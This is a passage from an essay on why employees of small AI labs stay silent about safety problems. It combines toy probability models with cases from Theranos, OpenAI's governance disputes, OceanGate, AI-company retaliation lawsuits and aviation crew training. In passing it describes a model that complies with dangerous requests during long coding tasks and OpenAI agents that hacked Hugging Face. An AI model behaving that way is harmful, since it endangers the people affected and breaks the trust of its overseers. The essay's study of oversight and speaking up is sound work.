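Suppose the founders of the example lab find an unsigned note saying that the new model complies with dangerous requests in the middle of a long coding task. Only three employees knew this. With no other evidence, the founders have a one-in-three chance of guessing who wrote the note.

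The founders probably have other evidence about who wrote the note. The engineer objected to the last release, so they think she is five times as likely to have written it as each of the other two people who knew. With a weight of 5 for her and 1 for each of the others, the probability that she wrote it is 5/7, or 71 per cent. If sixty people had known, it would be 5/(5 + 59), or 8 per cent.

| People who knew | Suspicion of her if she has never complained | Suspicion if she seems five times as likely as each of the others |
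|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 71% |
| 13 | 8% | 29% |
| 60 | 2% | 8% |

In the earlier calculation, her expected gain from speaking was 5 and her expected loss was 10. Suppose that if she writes an unsigned note instead, her expected loss is proportional to how strongly the founders suspect her. If she had never complained before, the loss would fall to 3.3 and she would write the note. Because she has complained, it falls only to 7.1, which is still more than the gain, so she stays silent. Anonymity in a small lab therefore least protects the people who have already shown that they will object.

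It also puts her colleagues at risk, because the other 29 per cent of the founders' suspicion falls on two people who did nothing. She may keep quiet to spare them.

An anonymous reporter is no harder to identify at a large employer if only three people there know the fact. The engineer could tell the other ten employees first, which would cut the founders' suspicion of her from 71 to 29 per cent, but any of the ten might mention it to a founder. An outside hotline could withhold her name, but the founders would still know how few people had the information. An unsigned note is also easier to dismiss, because the founders can't ask the writer how she ran the test.

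### Four possible listeners

If she gives her name, she needs a listener who is independent of the decision, knows enough to understand the problem, and can do something about it. Nobody at the example lab clearly meets all three conditions.

| Listener | Independent? | Informed? | Able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder leading the release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Co-founder | Partly | Usually | Yes, with the funder's vote |
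| Board | No, the founders hold two of three seats | The funder's representative knows what the founders report | On paper |
| Funder | Of the founders, but not of the lab's success | Rarely | Yes, mainly by withdrawing |

The co-founder is probably the best person for her to tell. The two founders outvote the funder's representative only while they agree, so the co-founder can stop the release, two votes to one, by siding with the representative. But co-founders own similar stakes and are often friends. If these two tell each other everything, the other founder will hear whatever she tells the co-founder in confidence.

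The funder has plenty of power, but it is hard to use in moderation. The engineer may be willing to risk a delayed release, but not the twelve jobs that would be lost if the funder withdrew. She has probably never met the funder's representative, and the founders could see a private call to their main funder as an attack on the lab.

Adding one independent director would leave the two founders facing two other directors, and a tied vote would usually change nothing. Adding two would let the other three directors outvote the founders, provided that all three agreed and the founders could not replace them.

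### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company that grew to about 800 employees, shows how little a distinguished board can help. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed it, reports in *Bad Blood* (2018) that two executives told the board in 2008 that they thought the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was presenting unrealistic revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours and soon dismissed both executives.

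Theranos's board once had the votes to remove Elizabeth Holmes, but by the end of 2013 each of her shares carried 100 votes, which gave her more than 99 per cent of the total. Her directors included former cabinet secretaries, senators and military commanders, but few knew much about blood tests. One director, the former secretary of state George Shultz, later testified that the board never took votes because Holmes would decide anyway.

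Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and became worried about the accuracy of its tests. He wrote to Holmes in 2014, got a contemptuous reply from her deputy, and took his concerns to his grandfather. Few employees have better access to a director, yet his grandfather believed Holmes.

Holmes's case is extreme, since a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors. Most founders of AI labs are not frauds, and an honest founder may welcome a test result that a dishonest one would hide. The case is famous because the company collapsed, while boards that listened to a worried employee and quietly fixed the problem get little attention. But a director who relies on an honest founder's account can still be misled if the founder is mistaken.

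### A warning to the main funder

OpenAI's early history includes a rare written record of people in a small AI lab warning their main funder. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, wrote in a July 2017 email that OpenAI had 55 people. Musk and Altman, also co-founders, jointly chaired the board.

In 2017 Musk was close to being a dominant funder of OpenAI. He had promised in November 2015 to cover whatever other donors did not provide, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In notes from November 2017, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recorded Musk complaining that he hadn't expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash contributions. Musk later claimed to have given about $38 million, roughly 60 per cent of the early funding (New India Abroad, *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*). His share looks smaller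 over a longer period, since OpenAI (2025) told a court that it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020.

That summer, the founders agreed that OpenAI needed more money than donations could supply and began negotiating over a for-profit company. On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people.

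A week later, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment when they realized they had never raised several important concerns. They had been "afraid of harming the relationship, having you think less of us", or losing Musk and Altman as partners. Both men were founders, but their reasons were much the same as those the employees in Milliken's interviews gave for staying silent.

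Their main concern was that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation showed otherwise. He had also said that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so their leaving would no longer stop it.

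They questioned Altman too. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wrote that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and they credited Altman with standing his ground on the issue when they were ready to ignore it. Altman therefore did act as a check on another co-founder, even though the same email doubted his motives.

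Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He said they could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he thought, he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. In a second message, he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

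Altman replied in one line that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He didn't address the questions about himself, though he may have done so in person, since Sutskever and Brockman had asked for all four to meet that day. OpenAI's page dates his reply to the same day, but Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which reproduces the court's copy, dates it to the next morning.

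### What the court record adds

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the organization's charitable purpose. The trial in spring 2026 produced more evidence about the dispute, most of it from people with a stake in the outcome.

OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk stopped donating $5 million a quarter in the middle of the discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control, and that he had thought Musk was going to hit him (AFP's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*). Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Musk told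 jurors that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*), which fits his email of 13 September.

Brockman's private notes make Musk's suspicions look more reasonable. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed them to rebut Musk's selective quotations. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that in truth they wanted Musk out. OpenAI says the two never accepted Musk's terms and kept trying to find a way forward with him.

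An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this finding (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict therefore doesn't establish whose account of 2017 is right.

The two founders did speak up, so the episode is better evidence about the consequences of speaking up than about silence. The consequences were serious, since Musk, their largest donor, announced that he would stop funding OpenAI on the same day they raised a concern about who would control a dangerous technology. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI did not announce Microsoft's first $1 billion until July 2019. His anger may have had more to do with the collapsing deal than with their concern, since he asked them to promise to stay, not to take anything back.

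Speaking up also worked, in that Musk did not get control. But Musk's plan needed Sutskever and Brockman, and they could refuse to commit. The engineer at the example lab doesn't have that leverage, because the founders can release the model without her.

Sutskever and Brockman emailed their concerns to the two people they were concerned about. The board had at least one other member, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had joined the board when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. The published email does not list him as a recipient, and it is unclear whether anyone consulted him.

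### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI's founders thought about independent oversight before OpenAI existed. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that five people should decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases, and that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of them. That November, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and researchers' contracts would mention the rule.

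By November 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees, and Altman was both chief executive and a director. Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board, with three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman on 17 November.

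Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he said that doing so had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He waited even though he was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director. An ordinary employee with the same worries would have known far less about whether the board was safe to approach.

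Either D'Angelo or all three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three, using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever's secrecy protected the discussions but left the evidence weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people they described, and testified that it had not occurred to him to do so. One section accused Altman of lying about whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever said he had believed he knew what happened, but later realized his knowledge was second-hand. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

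Toner testified that the board removed Altman because of concerns about his honesty and candor and his resistance to board oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Altman denied being dishonest and called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The directors had the votes, but they could not run the company without its staff and money. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Investors led by Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023).

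Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, switched to supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

The directors who fired Altman had the legal power to do so, but they had poor information, no prepared explanation for the staff, and no plan for keeping the company together. If they had interviewed the witnesses first, they might have persuaded more people, or might have decided to keep him. Their failure therefore doesn't show that no board can restrain a popular founder.

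The dismissal may also have had little to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board. In its March 2024 summary of the firm's findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Even so, a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it would struggle to judge a safety concern.

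Opponents also attacked the directors' independence. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sutskever testified that within days of the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he remembered Toner as the director who most supported it. None of this shows that she acted for a rival, but it gave her opponents an argument against her independence.

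An independent director at the example lab would be in an even weaker position. If the board dismissed one founder and the other left with eight employees, the board would have little left to govern because five people would remain.

### Nonprofits and their grantmakers

A nonprofit may depend on very few donors, and those donors often support the places where its staff would look for their next job. A researcher who offends a leading AI safety grantmaker may find that it also funds most of the alternatives, while an engineer who falls out with a company's founders can join a rival with different investors. Nonprofits do have one less reason to ignore a warning, because they have no shareholders who want a quick return.

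Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which Open Philanthropy advised. Todd also listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. His estimate covers the whole field two years ago and leaves out money from companies and governments, so it does not show how dependent any single nonprofit is now.

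More donors help only if they decide separately. Suppose a public dispute gives each donor a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing. A nonprofit that gets 80 per cent of its budget from one donor then has a 10 per cent chance of a crippling loss. If four donors each supply 20 per cent and decide independently, the chance that at least three leave is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. But if all four follow the same adviser, that chance is 10 per cent again.

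In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described the fear this can produce. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticized how researchers study threats to humanity's survival. Much of that research drew money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In an accompanying forum post, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

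Cremer and Kemp added that they didn't know whether these fears were justified. Their account reports a warning from colleagues about funders, but it doesn't show that any funder punished anyone. They were also academics criticizing ideas in public, whereas the engineer wants to report a fault inside her own lab. But people can stay silent for fear of a punishment that would never come, and the colleagues who gave the warning evidently took the possibility seriously.

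Small AI safety organizations do get criticized publicly. In 2023, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published long critiques of two of them, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Its complaints about Redwood included weak research output, too few experienced machine learning researchers, and problems with the work culture. The group may have stayed anonymous because it feared funders, but people hide their names for many reasons. Its anonymity also makes it harder to judge what its members knew.

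In 2023, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. This is decent evidence that it wanted to hear objections to its ideas, but weaker evidence of how it would treat an employee who reported that the head of an organization it funded was careless. That employee would be questioning the funder's judgment of a person it had backed.

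Personal ties make it harder to find someone independent to tell. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, and shared a house with him and another OpenAI researcher. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, which were hard to avoid in such a small field. But an employee with a complaint about either researcher could reasonably have wanted to take it to someone other than Karnofsky.

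A critic whose grant application is rejected usually can't tell whether the proposal or the criticism was the reason, and neither can colleagues who hear about it. Funders can fairly point out that they turn down most applicants and that some critics' proposals are weak. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI safety grantmakers treat their critics differently from other applicants of similar quality.

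## What happens to people who speak, and what colleagues learn from it

Most employees have never warned a founder about a danger, so they judge the risk of doing so by what happened to someone who did. In a small company there may be only one such person. At OceanGate, an American company that took paying customers to deep-sea wrecks, that person was David Lochridge.

### OceanGate

OceanGate was much closer in size to the example lab than the well-known AI companies are. It had just over 30 employees at its peak, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). Stockton Rush was a co-founder, the chief executive, the chief pilot and the main investor. On 18 June 2023 the company's submersible, Titan, imploded on its way down to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four people with him.

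Lochridge became director of marine operations in 2016 and was responsible for the safety of crew and customers. He began inspecting the first version of Titan in December 2017. On 18 January 2018 he handed in a report in which he listed 26 components needing repair or further attention and said nobody should use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them.

The next day Lochridge spent two hours in a meeting with Rush and three other senior people, arguing for more tests of the hull. Rush, who recorded the conversation, said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful attitude to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the right way to do things was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take." Four days later OceanGate dismissed him. Its letter said that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull. He had ten minutes to clear his desk and leave,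 according to *OceanGate Titan*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

Two weeks after that, Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, that OceanGate had retaliated against him. He did not contact the Coast Guard himself. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the officer he wrote to never received the message. The investigator had a large backlog and never started on the complaint. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of, among other things, giving confidential information to OSHA. He withdrew his complaint in December, saying that he and his wife just wanted the ordeal to end.

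Anyone at OceanGate who followed the case saw a man with detailed evidence lose his job and then get sued for going to a regulator that did nothing.

The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that his colleagues saw what happened to him as a warning. It named eight primary causes of the disaster, one of which was OceanGate's use of firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Employees feared for their careers both at OceanGate and in the small submersible industry. The company's safety manual encouraged them to speak up. In 2022 a contractor raised concerns about the navigation system and about a loud bang that passengers had heard inside Titan. A director told her, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset," and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

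An official investigation that questioned witnesses and obtained a recording of the decisive meeting is much better evidence than a lawsuit, but it still has weaknesses. The investigators wrote after five deaths, when ignored warnings look prophetic, and Rush could not answer them. Lochridge's report was about a hull that OceanGate retired in 2019, and the hull that imploded was its replacement. No one surveyed the staff at the time, so the number of concerns they kept to themselves is unknown. Lochridge testified that it was "inevitable" that something would happen, according to Michigan Public (2025).

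### What one dismissal teaches

OceanGate at least told Lochridge in its letter that the disagreement was the reason for his dismissal. Colleagues usually know less about why someone was dismissed. Suppose the founders of the example lab dismiss a tester a week after he warned them about a model. They say his work was poor, and perhaps it was. The engineer, who is wondering whether to give a warning too, knows only that he spoke and then lost his job.

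She thinks founders are either punitive or fair. Punitive founders punish 60 per cent of the people who warn them. Fair founders never punish a warning, but 10 per cent of the people who warn them get into trouble soon afterwards for some other reason. Before the dismissal, she is 80 per cent sure that her founders are fair.

1. Her starting estimate of r, the chance of a penalty, is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, as in the earlier calculation.
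2. Of that 0.2, punitive founders account for 0.12. Once she has seen a dismissal, the chance that her founders are punitive is therefore 0.12 / 0.2, or 60 per cent.
3. Her new estimate of r is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

One dismissal has doubled r, so the expected loss from speaking has also doubled, from 10 to 20. A colleague who sees a 15 per cent chance of changing the founders' minds, and values that change at 100, expects a benefit of 15 from speaking. That colleague would have spoken before the dismissal but will not now.

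Neither of them is being paranoid. The engineer still thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the founders are fair and the tester did bad work. She has doubled her estimate because she can't rule out the other explanation. If the founders are fair, she has been misled even though she reasoned well.

A denial doesn't help much, because founders who had punished the tester for his warning would deny it too. To change her mind, the founders need evidence that punitive founders would struggle to produce, such as complaints about his work written before he gave the warning. But showing her his file would humiliate him and might break the law, so a decent employer who keeps it private can look to her like one who is hiding a punishment.

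She could also learn from what happens to the next people who speak.

| What the engineer has seen | Chance that the founders are punitive | Her estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 0.20 |
| One dismissal after a warning | 60% | 0.40 |
| Then one person who warned them without penalty | 40% | 0.30 |
| Then a second | 23% | 0.21 |
| Then a third | 12% | 0.16 |

It takes three harmless warnings to bring r below its starting value, but somebody has to give the first while r is 0.4. If nobody will, the founders never get a chance to show that they are fair, and people can stay silent even after everyone has forgotten what the tester did wrong.

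If the founders release the model anyway after the dismissal, p falls too, because the warning plainly achieved nothing. The dismissal also leaves the lab without somebody who was willing to object, as a quiet resignation would.

These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how a dismissal changes what people at an AI lab expect. There is good evidence for the general mechanism, though some of it comes from very different settings. In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 young children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw another adult punish the attacker copied him less. When Bandura offered the children treats for copying, the difference vanished. They had all learned the behavior, but some had held back from showing it. Similarly, an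 engineer who has watched a colleague lose his job for speaking up still knows what she knew about the model, but she may be less willing to say it.

Workplace evidence suggests that people are more likely to stay silent when they expect worse consequences for speaking up. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), studied American states that raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less painful. Employees there then sent OSHA more complaints about workplace safety. So some employees had been keeping quiet about safety concerns, partly because of what they would lose if they were fired.

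### Three disputes at AI companies

Three recent cases involve AI companies. No court or investigator has decided any of them, so they are evidence of what people allege and what their colleagues may have heard, but not that retaliation occurred.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims it dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull (OODA Loop, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*). He also claims that one had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door (Newsio).

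Gruendel also says that he presented a safety plan to two potential investors, who later invested, and that the company then changed the plan despite his warnings (this part of the complaint is described by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news). If so, the investors heard about safety once, from the person responsible for it, and had no particular reason to ask again.

Figure denies the allegations and told CNBC it fired him for poor performance. Investors valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, and it appears to employ several hundred people. No ruling on his claims appears to be public as of early December 2026.

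The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising safety concerns was part of Gruendel's job as head of product safety. Whenever the company dismissed him, and for whatever reason, he would probably have complained not long before. Timing is stronger evidence when the person rarely complains, or when earlier complaints were milder. Gruendel's lawyers seem aware of this, since they describe his last complaints as his "most direct and documented".

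Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He also says his attempts to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026).

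Kim also claims that an xAI co-founder disregarded Musk's own wishes about safety. This seems to conflict with the account of the former employee, quoted earlier, who said Musk saw safety measures as censorship, though both could be true at different times or about different risks. If Kim is right, a founder's concern for safety doesn't protect an employee when someone else decides what happens to them, and the employee may not find out in time whose view counts. The engineer at the example lab could have the same problem if the founder who cares about her test result isn't the one who manages her.

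SpaceX employs many thousands of people, so this case is the least like the example lab of the three. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling and no detailed public reply from xAI. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That gives him a reason to publicize the case, but losing the job did not shut him out of the field.

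**OpenAI.** OpenAI, which has several thousand employees, dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang about two months after the pacing letter. These dismissals are harder to interpret because the two sides disagree about what the offence was. OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

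Each of the three gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to examine how its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
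- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says that her work had once required access to the inbox, and that she had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with one outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. The two sides still disagreed on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) appeared, and neither seems to have published evidence that would settle the dispute.

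OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A company whose models can break into other companies has good reason to be strict about who sees what, and an employee can be right about safety and still careless with secrets. But the three employees' complaint about vagueness is fair whoever is right about the dismissals. Wang described the lesson as "you could be next, without being told why." If staff knew exactly which document someone had shared or which rule someone had broken, they could avoid doing the same and keep talking to evaluators. But the safest course is to stop talking to outside safety groups if they know only that the conduct had something to do with those groups.

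In their open letter, the three fired researchers wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). They had good contacts inside, but they had left and wanted to win their dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of the people who stayed. The memo is weak evidence against their claim, because a punitive employer could have written it too. Staff will learn more from whether OpenAI keeps giving outside evaluators real access, since that is hard to fake.

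### How often speaking ends badly

Lochridge is one of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and his experience was not unusual among them. As before, the ranges allow for unclear cases.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
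| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Only four of the 30 (13 per cent) reported anonymously, and two of those later lost their anonymity. Beri and Baker suspect that distress kept some people from thinking clearly about how to protect themselves. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Giving one's name can also be a sensible choice, because an employer may hesitate to punish someone the public is watching.

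The 60 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the engineer's chance of retaliation. It comes from only 30 cases, so chance alone could easily move it by 17 points either way. The sample was also drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. This probably pushes the figure up, because retaliation makes a better story and so makes a whistleblower more likely to become well known. But the lists also leave out people whose employers retaliated and stopped them before anyone listened, which pushes the figure down. The low share of anonymous reports is even less reliable, because people who report anonymously are less likely to become well known.

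The cases also differ from the engineer's. The median organization had about 38,000 employees, over 2,500 times as many as the example lab. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organization, but at least 83 per cent eventually told an outsider. The retaliation percentages cover the whole process, so they don't show how much of the retaliation followed raising a concern privately with a boss, which is all the engineer is considering.

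A much broader survey found less retaliation. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from improper treatment, surveyed about 42,000 of them. The board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing perceived a threat or act of reprisal. The reports of wrongdoing were mostly ordinary ones that no journalist heard about.

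A third is still a lot, and more than the 0.2 in the engineer's first calculation. But some of those employees may have mistaken an unrelated setback for reprisal, as colleagues do, and others may not have recognized a reprisal because nobody announced it. Federal employees are also much harder to dismiss than people who work at will, so the figure for a private company could well be higher. The survey also adds to the evidence on futility, because employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about reprisal.

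The gap between the two studies matters because most AI employees know of somebody like Lochridge from the news, but few have read a survey of civil servants. If they judge their own risk from famous cases, they are unknowingly relying on the kind of sample that Beri and Baker warn about.

### When a warning works

Some warnings do change decisions, even at OceanGate. In the spring of 2019, Rush wanted his director of engineering to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. The director refused because the hull was flexing too much and its sensors were giving worrying readings. He had been at the meeting with Lochridge sixteen months earlier, so he knew what could happen to people who disagreed with Rush about the hull. But Rush was asking for his approval, so the director had a far better chance of changing the decision than Lochridge had with a report.

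Rush agreed to more test dives. On 29 May, before one of them, a pilot shone a light into the gap behind the submersible's lining and found a crack in the hull. He raised the alarm at once, and the expedition never took place. OceanGate eventually retired the hull after a pressure test. The refusal and the pilot's alarm may have saved lives that summer.

People continued to object after Lochridge was dismissed. During a shallow dive in 2021, a pilot reported a fault in the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air and asked to surface. Rush refused at first, but gave way when a later director of engineering pressed him. So the staff of a company with an overbearing founder can still sometimes stop him.

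Colleagues learn less than they should from successes like these, because they are much harder to see. When a warning prevents harm, there may be no sign that anything was wrong. OceanGate actively hid the crack. It blamed the cancelled expedition on trouble with the support ship, and a former intern said employees had instructions to keep the crack secret. At the example lab, the founders might postpone a release after a warning and tell everyone it needed "more polish". Twelve people would then miss the best evidence they could get that speaking up is worthwhile.

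The director was himself dismissed in July 2019, and there are three explanations for it. A letter from Rush blamed structural changes after the cancelled expedition. According to the director, Rush told him over lunch that two board members thought he should have known the hull was unsound, and that either he or Rush had to go. The director also testified that his refusal to approve the hull had angered Rush and cost him his job. The Coast Guard's investigators leaned towards the last explanation. A colleague in 2019 could not have been sure of it, but would still have had good reason to hesitate before refusing Rush anything.

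By 2023 another director of engineering had left because he thought OceanGate was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him, so the final expedition set out while the company had no director of engineering, a role whose holder had once been able to refuse.

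## Training people to challenge a superior in aviation and medicine

OceanGate's director of engineering could stop an expedition because Rush needed his approval. Most junior people have no such power and must persuade somebody who does. Airlines have trained crews to do this since the early 1980s through crew resource management (CRM), and hospitals later adopted similar training. CRM also trains captains to ask for corrections and act on them.

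### Two crashes

On 27 March 1977, KLM and Pan Am Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Low cloud hid the planes from each other, and the KLM captain had begun his take-off without clearance from air traffic control (ATC). According to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, his first officer had already corrected him once, saying, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain told him to ask for it, then began the take-off while the first officer was still on the radio, and this time the first officer did not object.

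About twenty seconds into the take-off, the flight engineer heard a radio message suggesting that the Pan Am plane was still on the runway. "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" he asked. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Nobody raised the question again, and the planes collided about thirteen seconds later.

Spain's accident report, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. If so, they kept quiet because they believed him, and a promise not to punish them would have made no difference. The report's conclusions put less weight on hierarchy, which people often emphasize when they retell the accident, than on other factors. The captain was worried about a strict limit on working hours, the visibility kept changing, two radio messages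 had interfered with each other, and the first officer's wording had been ambiguous.

The second crash came in December 1978, when United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear fault, then ran out of fuel. Ten of the 189 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) describes the crew mentioning fuel repeatedly. When the captain planned for another fifteen minutes in the air, the flight engineer told him this would "really run us low on fuel here," but the captain carried on. The first officer twice asked how much fuel they had. But neither man told the captain how many minutes of fuel remained, or that he should land now.

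The NTSB concluded that the two junior crew members had failed either to grasp how serious the situation was or to get their concern across. It noted that a captain's stature and management style can put subtle pressure on a crew to conform. It wanted airlines to teach junior crew to be assertive and captains to involve their crews in decisions.

### From a hint to taking over

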